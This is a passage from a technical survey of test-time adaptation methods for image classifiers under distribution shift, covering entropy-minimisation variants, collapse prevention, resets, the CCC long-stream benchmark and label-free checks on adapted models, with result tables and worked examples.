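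Preventing collapse did not reliably improve calibration. With the ResNet, DSBR cut the expected calibration error on the lymph-node patches from 8.4% to 2.9% but raised it on mammograms from 38.4% to 41.7%.

### CAMA's reference distribution

CAMA (calibrated anti-collapse marginal alignment) sets a target for the average prediction of each batch. It works in three steps:

1. Before adapting, run the first few batches and rank the classes for each image. Give each class a weight of 1 divided by its rank, scale each image's weights to add up to 1, and average them over the images to get a score sₖ for class k.
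2. Turn the scores into a reference distribution π, with πₖ proportional to (sₖ + 0.05)^0.1.
3. On every batch, minimise (1/B) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + λ × KL(p̄ ‖ π).

Ranks help because the softmax exaggerates small differences between logits, so a corruption that slightly favours one class can give it a very high probability. When Kang and Guo used the average predicted probabilities as the reference instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C dropped from 79.5% to 68.0%.

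To choose λ, CAMA compares the sizes of the two terms' gradients on the first batches and sets the ratio λ₀ that makes them equal. Small batches give a noisy average, so it then shrinks the weight towards 1:

λ = 1 + (λ₀ − 1) × B/(B + K − 1)

With 64 images and 1,000 classes, only 6% of the excess over 1 remains.

The guarantee against collapse is easiest to see with a uniform reference. If every image has the same prediction p, the loss becomes λ log K − (λ − 1)H(p). When λ is greater than 1, certainty about one class gives the highest loss of any shared prediction. For other references, Kang and Guo prove that the shared prediction with the lowest loss gives every class some probability. Their theorem concerns where the minimum of the loss lies, so it does not by itself guarantee that a limited number of training steps will avoid collapse.

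CAMA avoided class collapse in tests on seven vision-language models. For every model and every CIFAR-10-C corruption, the most frequently predicted class's share of predictions stayed within about 5 percentage points of its true share.

| Mean accuracy with CLIP, highest severity (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 61.2 | 35.8 | 24.5 |
| Tent | 62.0 | 38.0 | 25.2 |
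| Best of the other methods tested | 73.9 | 44.5 | 32.4 |
| CAMA without information maximisation | 65.4 | 33.1 | 16.4 |
| CAMA | 79.5 | 48.8 | 34.9 |

The fourth row shows results with only the pull towards the reference. This was worse than not adapting on two of the three benchmarks, so besides a spread of predicted classes, the model needs a signal that separates the images.

CAMA was the most accurate method in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark. It also raised the accuracy of an ordinary vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 from 81.0% to 90.5% on the corrupted images, compared with 82.8% for Tent. The theory about text features does not cover that model, so the benefit probably has a more general source. CAMA reduced the average cosine between CLIP's features on corrupted CIFAR-10 images to about 0.66, well below the 0.79 on clean ones, so it did more than restore the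 original features.

### Splitting entropy into two parts

The entropy formula itself contains two opposing forces. Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, write it in terms of the logits zₖ as

H = −Σₖ pₖzₖ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Minimising the first part raises the logits of likely classes. Minimising the second lowers every logit in proportion to its probability.

Logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 give softmax probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy of 0.90 is the sum of two parts: the negative of the probability-weighted average logit, which is −1.40, and the log-sum-exp of the logits, which is 2.30.

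| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push from the first part | +0.83 | +0.21 | −0.04 |
| Push from the second part | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Total | +0.23 | −0.09 | −0.14 |

Ma and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this combination. The total push shrinks to zero as a prediction approaches certainty, so the model learns little from the images that are probably most reliable. The second part restrains each class according to its probability for the current image, regardless of how often the model predicts that class for other images, so the model can predict easy classes more and more often. On ImageNet images with Gaussian noise, ordinary entropy minimisation left a transformer predicting some classes far more often than others, even though the true classes were balanced.

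Their method, AdaDEM, changes both parts. It divides the first by the total size of its gradient, which keeps confident images influential. It replaces the second with a penalty based on a running average of the model's predictions. For example, if class 1 made up 90% of recent predictions, its penalty in the table would be 0.90 instead of 0.60. Ignoring the rescaling of the first part, the total push on class 1 would then be −0.07, so its logit would fall.

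| Accuracy, adapting to one corruption at a time (%) | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Tent | 40.0 | 53.1 |
| First part alone | 41.7 | 48.6 |
| AdaDEM, rescaling only | 43.7 | 54.0 |
| AdaDEM, running average only | 44.4 | 58.1 |
| AdaDEM | 44.8 | 61.5 |

The running average helped more than the rescaling, especially on the transformer, which suggests that uneven class frequencies were the larger problem. Ma and colleagues found that AdaDEM worked over a range of learning rates about ten times wider than Tent's, which matters when users have no labels for tuning. However, the rescaling may worsen calibration because it keeps raising the confidence of predictions that are already nearly certain.

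### ZeroSiam's two branches

*ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both inflated logits and collapse. It treats both as shortcuts, meaning patterns that a very simple network could learn and that lower the loss without improving predictions.

ZeroSiam runs the feature extractor once and uses the resulting features in two ways. The target branch passes them straight to the classifier head, giving a prediction pᵗ. The online branch first passes them through a small linear layer, called the predictor, giving pᵒ. The loss is

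L = H(pᵒ) + KL(pᵒ ‖ pᵗ) + KL(pᵗ ‖ pᵒ)

The gradient treats pᵗ as a constant, so the two branches play different roles. The predictor initially leaves the features unchanged, so the first update is the same as an ordinary entropy step. It can then quickly learn simple shortcuts, such as making all the features larger. This makes pᵒ more confident than pᵗ, and the divergence terms penalise the difference.

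We can calculate the effect on inflated logits when the target prediction stays at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 while the online branch multiplies the same logits by a growing factor.

| Online logits multiplied by | Entropy | Both divergences | ZeroSiam loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

ZeroSiam's loss starts to rise again even as entropy keeps falling, which limits how much the logits grow. The limit is not absolute, because both branches share the feature extractor, and the target logits can grow as training changes it. When Chen and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to snowy images, the logits grew slowly and then levelled off under ZeroSiam, but grew rapidly under Tent.

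On shuffled ImageNet-C images at the highest severity, accuracy averaged over five networks was 29.0% before adaptation, 33.5% with Tent and 50.1% with ZeroSiam. ZeroSiam took no longer than Tent. On the ResNet-50 with group normalisation, ZeroSiam averaged about 48.6%, close to DSBR's 49.7%, although the two figures come from separate experiments.

Chen and colleagues also adapted the networks one image at a time, using only images the networks had misclassified. Accuracy on the full datasets fell from 29.0% without adaptation to 21.7% with Tent, but rose to 52.0% with ZeroSiam. Press and colleagues had found that Tent could still gain about ten points from misclassified images, but they used a milder corruption. Adapting on wrong predictions seems to be far more harmful when the shift is severe.

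The theoretical claim is less well supported than the experimental results. Predicting the same class for every image can still minimise the loss, because the entropy and both divergences are zero when both branches are certain of that class. Chen and colleagues state that the design rules out such minima, but their stability proof assumes that the target branch has not collapsed. The proof also requires a large enough weight on the divergences, whereas the experiments fix that weight at 1. The design still seems to make collapse harder to reach during training.

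The losses can be compared directly on a problem with ten equally common classes. CAMA's figure uses a uniform reference and a λ of 4.2, the average λ on CIFAR-10-C.

| Loss (nats) | Certain of one class for every image | Certain, with all classes equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0 | 0 |
| Information maximisation | 0 | −2.30 |
| DSBR | 0 | 0 |
| CAMA | 9.67 | 0 |
| ZeroSiam | 0 | 0 |

Only information maximisation and CAMA assign a higher loss to the collapsed model. DSBR and ZeroSiam have to keep training away from it.

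### When the true classes are unbalanced

A method that spreads predictions over the classes can do harm when the true classes are uneven. If 85% of the predictions are "normal", the predictions alone do not show whether this is an error, as it was for hospital 5, or an accurate description of a clinic where few patients have cancer.

Suppose 10% of a clinic's patches contain tumour and a model classifies every patch correctly with complete certainty. Its information-maximisation loss is −0.33. The loss would fall to −0.69 if the model relabelled normal patches as tumour until the two predicted classes were equal in size, so minimising this loss can make a perfect model less accurate.

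CAMA is meant to avoid this by estimating the class frequencies from the data, but its formula flattens the estimate so much that little of the information remains. At this clinic, the reference would be about 51% normal and 49% tumour. Kang and Guo report that their reference performed within 0.1 points of one built from the true class frequencies, but their benchmarks are balanced, so an almost uniform reference was bound to do well.

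DSBR gives classes equal weight in the loss but does not require the model to predict them equally often. If the model is perfectly certain, its entropy is zero and the loss does not change it. Uncertain predictions are more easily shifted, since at this clinic each tumour prediction would count nine times as much as each normal one. Nielen and colleagues tested DSBR on a version of ImageNet-C with severe class imbalance, where it raised a transformer's balanced accuracy from 39.8% to 54.0%, compared with 45.7% for Tent. Balanced accuracy weights rare and common classes equally, so it can hide extra false alarms in the common classes. A temporary imbalance can also distort the running estimate. On streams sorted by class, DSBR scored 42.2% on the transformer with α = 0.9 and 56.2% with α = 0.99, compared with 53.0% for Tent.

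AdaDEM does not assume that labels are uniform, and Ma and colleagues present its running estimate, which adapts to the stream, as a way to avoid such assumptions. But the estimate comes from the model's own predictions, so AdaDEM cannot distinguish classes that are common from those that are only overpredicted, and it penalises both more heavily.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to ZeroSiam, because its loss contains no class frequencies. It averaged 52.9% over the same five networks when the images arrived in class order, slightly more than with shuffled images. However, its target branch starts with whatever skew the shift has caused, and nothing in the loss directly corrects that skew.

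Outside information, where available, can settle the question. A laboratory often knows from its records roughly what share of its slides contain tumour. It could use that share as the reference π in CAMA's loss, which accepts any distribution that gives every class some probability. The share of small patches that contain tumour would need a separate estimate, because most patches from a slide with cancer can be normal.

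## Long, mixed and unbalanced data streams

Experiments on entropy minimisation usually use shuffled images with one kind of corruption, in batches of 64 or more, and start from a fresh copy of the source model for each new corruption. In a hospital, by contrast, one patient's slides arrive together, so thousands of patches in a row may be normal. A reference laboratory may receive several stains on the same day, and an urgent slide may arrive alone. Because every update in test-time adaptation carries over to the next batch, a bad stretch of data can harm predictions long after it has passed.

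### How a stream distorts the normalisation statistics

Online methods usually compute the batch-normalisation mean μ and standard deviation σ from the current batch, which works only if the batch resembles the rest of the data.

Small batches make the estimates noisy. If a channel's average varies from image to image with standard deviation s, the mean of n images typically misses the true mean by s/√n. This error is s/8 for a batch of 64, s/2 for a batch of four, and s for a single image.

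Mixing several shifts in one batch produces a mean that suits none of them. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 on one laboratory's slides and 4 on another's, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. A batch drawn equally from both has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. After normalisation, the first laboratory's values average −0.71 and the second's +0.71, when both should average 0.

Normalising with batch statistics can remove the signal that identifies a class when the stream contains long runs of that class. If a channel averages 3 on tumour patches and 1 on normal ones, a balanced batch has a mean of 2, so after normalisation tumour patches are positive on average and normal patches negative. A batch of only tumour patches has a mean of 3, so normalisation centres them on 0, halfway between where the two classes fall in the balanced batch.

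Group and layer normalisation compute their statistics from each image separately, so the rest of the batch cannot distort them. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether Tent is more stable with these normalisation layers. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

| Accuracy (%) | Unadapted | Tent, batches of one | Tent, 15 corruptions mixed | Tent, classes in order |
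|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 18.0 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 30.6 | 21.5 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | 29.9 | 47.7 | 16.5 | 47.3 |

On orderly data, Tent had raised the batch-normalised network's accuracy to about 43%, the average of the single-corruption results in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Any one of the three stream conditions turned that gain into near-total failure. Performance deteriorated badly when batches held fewer than eight images.

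The transformer performed well on single images and class runs, but Tent failed on all three networks when corruptions were mixed. At severity 3, however, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy on the mixture from 53.8% to 70.2%, while the group-normalised network still fell from 54.0% to 33.1%. On shuffled images with severe Gaussian noise, Tent improved the batch-normalised network but made the group-normalised one worse than it was without adaptation. The networks differ in more than their normalisation layers, as their unadapted accuracies suggest, so the layers may not explain the whole pattern.

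A batch-normalised model that receives images one at a time can adapt on a sliding window of recent images. In the 2022 experiments, Tent with a window of 64 reached 29.5% accuracy on severe Gaussian noise, compared with 0.1% when adapting on single images and 2.2% without adaptation. A window does not help if all the recent images belong to one class.

### Drift of the shift parameters

Distorted statistics affect only the current batch, but changes to the trained parameters accumulate. In *Logit-Adjusted Test-Time Adaptation under Partial Class Imbalance*, Weerasinghe, Tennakoon and colleagues traced one such change to the shift parameters β in the batch-normalisation layers.

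Suppose the layer sits directly before a linear classifier head, in which class k has the weight vector wₖ. If nearly all the images belong to class c, each entropy step moves β a small distance a along w꜀. For every image, whatever its class, this changes the logits by

- class c: a‖w꜀‖²
- any other class k: a(wₖ · w꜀)

Class c gains the most unless another class has a longer weight vector pointing in nearly the same direction. The steps add up because they all point the same way. Weerasinghe and colleagues extend the argument to earlier layers by treating later layers as fixed and the strength of each step as constant. Their proof therefore establishes the direction of the drift but little about its size.

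When a small network trained on MNIST was adapted to a stream of noisy images containing only the digit 5, accuracy rose at first and then declined, and the features of other digits moved towards those of the 5s. Accuracy stayed stable when the stream contained all ten digits.

Their correction changes the logits inside the entropy loss:

z′ₖ = zₖ + τ log πₖ

Here πₖ is a running estimate of how common class k is, and τ is normally 1. For each batch, the method counts the predictions of each class, takes the square roots of these counts to reduce the differences between classes, and blends the result into the estimate.

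In an invented two-class batch, nine images favour class A by 3 logits and one favours class B by 3. Plain entropy minimisation pushes each prediction equally hard towards its favoured class, so the net push is 1.08 towards A. The correction uses the square roots of nine and one, normalised to π values of 0.75 and 0.25, which add 1.10 to A's score relative to B's on every image. The nine A predictions become almost certain, so their push weakens, while the B prediction becomes less certain and its push strengthens. The net push falls to 0.38. If the initial leads are only 1 logit, however, the correction makes the B image favour A as well, and the net push rises from 1.57 to 1.86. The method evidently needs reasonably confident predictions and a sound estimate of π. With vision transformers, Weerasinghe and colleagues let the estimate settle for 100 steps first, because early errors could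 otherwise cause collapse.

Weerasinghe and colleagues tested the correction on ImageNet-C streams containing only 100 of the 1,000 classes, and measured accuracy on held-out images from all 1,000. At the highest severity, it raised Tent's average accuracy over the run from 23.7% to 34.4%, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted network. Tent's peak accuracy had been 64% above its average, a sign of a steep decline, and the correction reduced that gap to 5%. The correction also raised EATA's average accuracy from 25.9% to 29.4% and SAR's from 32.6% to 34.5%.

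### EATA's filters and weight penalty

EATA, the method from the 2022 paper, limits both which images train the model and how far the weights can move. It processes each batch as follows:

1. Discard images whose entropy is above 40% of the maximum, which is 2.76 nats for 1,000 classes.
2. Discard images whose predictions are too similar to the running average of earlier predictions.
3. Weight each remaining image by exp(2.76 − H), where H is its entropy, so a nearly certain prediction counts almost 16 times as much as one at the threshold.
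4. Add a penalty for changing important weights, and update the scales γ and shifts β.

The second filter saves computation, since similar predictions give similar gradients, and it probably also protects against collapse. On ImageNet, it skips samples whose predictions have a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the running average. If that average is close to uniform, a near-certain prediction exceeds the limit once its class has about 1.6 times an equal share of the average, so the filter skips confident predictions of classes that the model predicts too often.

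On severe Gaussian noise, the entropy rule cut Tent's error from 71.6% to 65.7%. Adding the similarity rule brought it to 65.0%, with only 19,121 of the 50,000 images needing a gradient step. Niu and colleagues argue that uncertain predictions give unreliable gradients. *The Entropy Enigma* reports that Tent can learn from misclassified images, which fits poorly with that explanation, but the filters did improve accuracy.

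The penalty is

λ Σᵢ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ⁰ is the source value of parameter i, and ωᵢ measures how strongly that parameter affects predictions on familiar data. To find ωᵢ, EATA takes some unlabelled images resembling the source data, uses the model's top class for each as its label, and averages the squared gradient of the ordinary training loss. Niu and colleagues used 2,000 images, although 300 were enough. A hospital that has replaced its own scanner may have such images in its archive, but one that received the model from elsewhere may not.

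EATA aims to prevent forgetting, a loss of accuracy on data like the source data. When Niu and colleagues adapted models to 15 corruptions in succession without resetting them, Tent's accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell towards zero after the first three corruptions. EATA kept nearly all its accuracy on clean images and averaged 48.0% on corrupted ones, as good as when it was reset before each corruption.

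These safeguards do not repair the normalisation statistics. EATA's accuracy on the batch-normalised ResNet-50 was 0.9% when the classes came in order and 0.1% when images came one at a time.

### SAR

The 2023 paper introduced SAR (sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimisation) for models with group or layer normalisation. Its design was based on how gradients behaved when Tent adapted a group-normalised network to severe noise. The gradient suddenly grew, then dropped almost to zero as the model assigned every image to one class. At severity 3, the gradient stayed within a steady range and the model adapted well. Niu and colleagues concluded that a few images with large gradients caused the collapse, although the later experiments on prediction bias cast doubt on that.

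Filtering images directly by gradient size is impractical because the typical size varies with the model and the shift. Clipping large gradients did not work well either, because a strict limit left almost no gain in accuracy and a loose one failed to prevent collapse. SAR instead filters out images whose entropy exceeds EATA's threshold of 2.76 nats, which removes some of those with large gradients.

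To make the model less sensitive to the rest, SAR looks for a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights hardly alter the entropy. Each update takes two steps:

1. Compute the gradient and move the weights a distance of 0.05 in the direction that raises entropy fastest.
2. Compute the gradient again at that point, return to the original weights, and apply the second gradient there.

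For example, the one-parameter loss ½cθ² has a minimum of zero for any curvature c. Moving θ by 0.05 from the minimum raises the loss to 1.25 if c is 1,000, but only to 0.0125 if c is 10, so minimising the loss at the displaced point favours flatter minima. Flatness alone does not rule out collapse, because a collapsed model also has gradients close to zero.

For that case, SAR keeps a running average of the entropy and, as a last resort, restores the original γ and β if the average falls below a small threshold. The ablation below used streams in which the classes arrived in order.

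| Mean accuracy on ImageNet-C (%) | ResNet-50, group normalisation | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation | 24.6 | 47.6 |
| With the entropy threshold | 31.7 | 53.1 |
| With flat minima as well | 37.0 | 54.5 |
| With the reset as well | 37.0 | 58.2 |

The reset made no difference to the ResNet. On the transformer, it helped only on snow and frost, where it raised accuracy from about 20% to nearly 50%.

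| Accuracy (%) | Batches of one: EATA | SAR | Mixed corruptions: EATA | SAR | Classes in order: EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 36.5 | 34.5 | 38.1 | 38.3 | 31.6 | 37.2 |
| Vision transformer | 46.6 | 56.3 | 55.7 | 57.1 | 49.9 | 58.0 |

SAR did better in five of the six comparisons, took about 5% longer than Tent, and needed no source-like images. Despite its better averages, it still failed on some corruptions. When images arrived in class order, it lowered the ResNet's accuracy from 40.4% to 23.9% on snow and from 18.7% to 7.1% on elastic distortion.

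### What SAR² adds

SAR² monitors the features as well as the predictions. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, measured two quantities during adaptation. Redundancy is high when different features carry the same information, and they compute it from the squared correlations between features. Inequity is

log K − H(prediction for the average feature)

where K is the number of classes. The average over all classes should not resemble any one of them, so a fair model gives it a nearly uniform prediction and an inequity near zero. In a run that collapsed, inequity grew at an increasing rate early on, and redundancy shot up when the collapse came. Both stayed steady in a run that succeeded.

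SAR² adds both quantities to SAR's loss. It computes them from a running average feature for each predicted class instead of from the current batch, where a run of one class could make the redundancy term push images of that class apart. Common and rare classes count equally, so the inequity term does not require the model to predict all classes equally often. However, the averages depend on the model's own labels, which may be wrong.

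Niu and colleagues report an accuracy gain of 21.9% for SAR² over SAR on the group-normalised ResNet-50 when adaptation continued across corruptions with unbalanced classes. Across all their experiments, SAR's reset was triggered three times in total and SAR²'s was never triggered.

### The CCC benchmark

A method can look stable only because the test is too short. The usual long test joined the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions into a sequence of 750,000 images. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), a benchmark with 7.5 million images per run, or about 117,000 updates at 64 images per batch.

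Every CCC image has two corruptions. One fades while the other grows, as when fog turns to rain, and then a third begins to replace the second. To keep the difficulty constant, Press and colleagues measured an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy on every combination of corruptions and severities, using 463 million corrupted images. They then chose paths through these combinations that kept that accuracy near 34%, 17% or 2%. Each difficulty level has nine runs, which combine three orderings of the corruptions with three speeds of change.

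| Mean accuracy, ResNet-50 (%) | 750,000-image sequence | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Batch-normalisation adaptation | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Robust pseudo-labelling | 21.8 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Conjugate pseudo-labels | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| SLR (entropy-like loss with a diversity term) | 12.4 | 22.2 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
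| CoTTA (teacher and student) | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA (EATA without the weight penalty) | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA and CoTTA both performed well on the shorter sequence but fell below the unadapted model on at least two levels of CCC. Only EATA and RDumb beat batch-normalisation adaptation at every level. Batch-normalisation adaptation recomputes the statistics without training, so it has no training errors to accumulate. Over a long run, training made most of the other methods less accurate than recomputing the statistics alone. EATA's weight penalty left it 2 points behind ETA on the shorter sequence but 34 points ahead on CCC-Medium.

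RDumb runs ETA but restores the source weights every 1,000 steps. Resetting works because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. On held-out corruptions, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then declined more gradually, much like the two phases of feature drift described earlier. Press and colleagues chose the interval using four held-out corruptions, where accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000.

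EATA's success did not extend to every network. With one vision transformer, it scored 38.5% on CCC-Medium, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, while RDumb reached 50.2%. On CCC-Hard, EATA scored 8.6% against 22.0% unadapted. On the 750,000-image sequence, EATA had beaten the unadapted transformer by about 4 points. Strengthening the weight penalty did not help. RDumb could also do worse than no adaptation. On CCC-Hard, a Swin transformer scored 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% unadapted.

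Press and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the trained weights. Entropy minimisation kept making them larger, but they grew rapidly only after accuracy had fallen.

### Objections to fixed resets

A full reset discards useful learning along with the errors. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compared RDumb's accuracy over the ten batches before and after each reset on CCC-Hard. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.6 points, and the others raised it by an average of 4.3. The average reset therefore lowered accuracy by about 2 points at first, and its benefit came from preventing later decline. After a harmful reset, the model took an average of 214 batches to recover, a fifth of the time until the next reset.

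The reset interval is also arbitrary. A thousand steps suited the held-out corruptions, but nobody knows in advance when a hospital's data will change. Lim and colleagues altered CCC-Hard so that each corruption lasted a random length of time. They applied RDumb's resets to ROID, which continually blends source weights into the adapted model. The resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0% on an original CCC-Hard run but lowered it from 16.5% to 16.0% on the altered one.

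Their own method, ASR, resets part of the model when predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. To detect this, it averages the logits over a batch, applies the softmax, and computes the negative entropy of the result, which rises with concentration. ASR resets when this value exceeds its running average. It restores only some layers, starting with those nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin, and restores more when the value is further above the average. A weight penalty then pulls important parameters back towards values learned before the reset.

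| Accuracy on CCC, ResNet-50 (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA with COME's loss | 6.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| ETA with RDumb's resets | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |

About 38% of ASR's resets still lowered accuracy, but by only 2.5 points on average, and recovery took 32 batches. Partial resets seem to matter at least as much as timing. In an ablation with ROID on CCC-Hard, accuracy fell from 21.4% to 17.2% when resets came at a fixed interval, and to 16.0% when they were full. ASR has its own settings, which Lim and colleagues tuned on a small part of a held-out CCC-Hard run and then used everywhere.

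The COME row shows that a loss designed to limit overconfidence does not always keep a model stable over a long stream. In the same reruns, EATA scored only 0.8% on CCC-Hard, compared with 8.7% in the original study, so its apparent stability on the hardest streams may depend on details of the implementation.

*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) keeps RDumb's loss but resets the model when its predictions change abruptly. One version tracks the running mean and standard deviation of the entropy and resets when the current value is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. Another applies the same rule to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current prediction and a reference. On CCC-Medium, the entropy version averaged 44.2% and the divergence version 43.8%, against 41.6% for RDumb. The entropy version gained 5.7 points when corruptions changed fastest and 0.5 when they changed slowest.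 Resets that moved the weights only halfway back to the source gave almost no average gain.

Mishra used runs of one million images rather than 7.5 million and did not test CCC-Hard, where fixed resets left the most room for improvement. The entropy rule reacts to both rises and falls in entropy, so a new corruption can trigger a reset even if the model is healthy. A slow fall in entropy might never trigger one, because the running mean would fall with it. Mishra accepts that both signals may be unreliable when the classes are badly unbalanced.

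### Teachers that do not learn

Teacher–student methods try to avoid resets by giving the model a steadier source of labels. In CoTTA, the student learns to match a teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's:

new teacher = m × old teacher + (1 − m) × student

With m = 0.999, one bad batch hardly affects the teacher. But the source weights' share of the teacher after n batches is mⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 batches and less than 0.005% after 10,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, and it passes their errors on to the next student. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that averaging only delays the decline.

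They propose setting m to 1, which freezes the teacher's weights at their source values. The teacher still makes mistakes, but they no longer build up. The student can still improve on the teacher because the two receive differently altered copies of each image, and the student is trained to make consistent predictions across them. In a simplified test on CCC, a student that matched the teacher's predictions scored 1.6% when the teacher's weights were updated and 27.2% when they were frozen.

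The next table shows the results of applying the change to CoTTA and AdaContrast, which also trains the model to give similar features to different views of an image. The average is over CCC and four other datasets, each repeated 20 times.

| Accuracy (%) | CCC, batches of 10 | CCC, batches of 64 | Five-stream average, batches of 10 | Five-stream average, batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-normalisation adaptation | 22.5 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 46.4 |
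| EATA | 29.7 | 36.3 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| RDumb | 28.1 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 53.3 |
| AdaContrast | 0.4 | 2.4 | 26.0 | 38.2 |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 21.8 | 23.6 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| CoTTA | 17.3 | 8.3 | 16.9 | 42.7 |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 25.7 | 26.3 | 42.1 | 45.1 |

Freezing the teacher stopped both methods from failing on CCC, but with batches of 64 neither beat batch-normalisation adaptation. The case for freezing is stronger with small batches, where AdaContrast with a frozen teacher had the best average in the table.

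Freezing the teacher can also reduce the accuracy of a student that was doing well. On ImageNet-C repeated 20 times, it lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. When Sójka and colleagues extended that stream to 100 repetitions, a teacher updated very slowly (m = 0.9999) was more accurate than the frozen one over the first 20 repetitions but far less accurate by the end.

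## Deciding whether to adapt and checking the result without labels

Users choosing among these methods rarely have the labels to measure which one works best. They can instead base much of the choice on facts about the deployment, and catch the worst failures with a few quick checks afterwards.

### The order of decisions

The first step is to save source statistics, which only the developer can do. Storing a histogram of each feature and logit makes it possible to use feature restoration (FR and BUFR) later. If privacy rules allow, the developer should also provide about a thousand labelled source images for tuning and monitoring. A hospital that receives only the weights has to choose among batch-normalisation adaptation, entropy-based methods and simple corrections such as NEO.

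The user then has to judge whether the shift is a measurement shift, for example by asking whether the model would have classified the same specimen correctly if the old equipment had recorded it. If so, and if the histograms exist, BUFR is the natural choice. New visual styles or new kinds of object require new features, so SHOT suits them better. No method that uses only unlabelled images can handle what Xiao and Snoek call concept shift, in which the images stay the same but their correct labels change. For instance, two laboratories might disagree on whether a tiny cluster of tumour cells counts as a metastasis.

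Restoration is the better choice when target data is scarce, but entropy-based methods become competitive with a large archive. If the equipment will stay the same, the user can collect a batch, adapt once and freeze the result, which avoids the failures that build up over a stream. If conditions keep changing, an online method with resets is more suitable, preferably on a model without batch normalisation. Speed also matters in that case. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* tests methods on images arriving at a constant rate, which penalises slow methods, and reports that SHOT (2020) outperformed SAR (2023).

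If staff will use only the predicted class, overconfidence does little harm and entropy minimisation remains an option. If they will act on the confidence scores, restoration is safer, provided it recovers most of the lost accuracy. CLIP users can correct the scores afterwards with ZAEC, but correcting a conventional classifier's scores will probably require a labelled sample.

Leaving the model unadapted is also an option. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) adapted a network to DomainNet-126, a dataset of 126 kinds of object in four visual styles. The unadapted network scored 54.7%, while Tent scored 52.2%, SAR 52.8% and EATA 54.4%, even though the researchers used true labels to choose the settings. Part of the loss may come from using batches of only ten images, which give noisy normalisation statistics.

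### Checks that need no labels

Counting the predictions in each class reveals a collapse. The counts can't distinguish a biased model from a real change in class frequencies, so the user needs to compare them with outside records of those frequencies. Counting also misses errors that cancel out. If a model labels as many tumour patches normal as it labels normal patches tumour, its class counts are still correct.

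A fall in mean entropy is not evidence that adaptation worked, because entropy minimisation lowers entropy whether accuracy rises or falls. When Cygert and colleagues chose Tent's settings by lowest entropy on CIFAR-100-C, accuracy was 5.3%, compared with 60.2% for the best settings. With EATA, accuracy rose as entropy fell, up to a point, then dropped as entropy fell further.

Comparing the adapted model with a frozen copy of the source model is more informative. If the two disagree on 3% of images, their accuracies can differ by at most 3 points, so adaptation has neither helped nor hurt much. Heavy disagreement is harder to interpret because it can result from either improvement or collapse. BUFR raised accuracy on the tumour patches from 55.8% to 89.7%, so it must have changed at least a third of the predictions, but a model whose predictions are evenly split between two classes would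 change half of them by collapsing onto one.

Where the frozen and adapted models disagree may be informative even when how much they disagree is not. *Should This Case Be Adapted?* (2026) studies medical segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, and measures how the pixels on which the two models differ group into connected regions. This measure can't be used for a classifier that gives one label per image.

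Measuring the size of the shift is not a reliable way to decide whether to adapt, either. *Validated Adaptation for Aerial Crowd Monitoring at Mass Gathering Scale* (2026) reports 525 runs of a model that counts people in drone images, and found no rank correlation between the size of the shift, measured without labels, and the damage to accuracy. The paper therefore recommends always adapting and watching for the worst cases, but this advice may not apply to classifiers that can collapse.

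### Estimating accuracy from changed predictions

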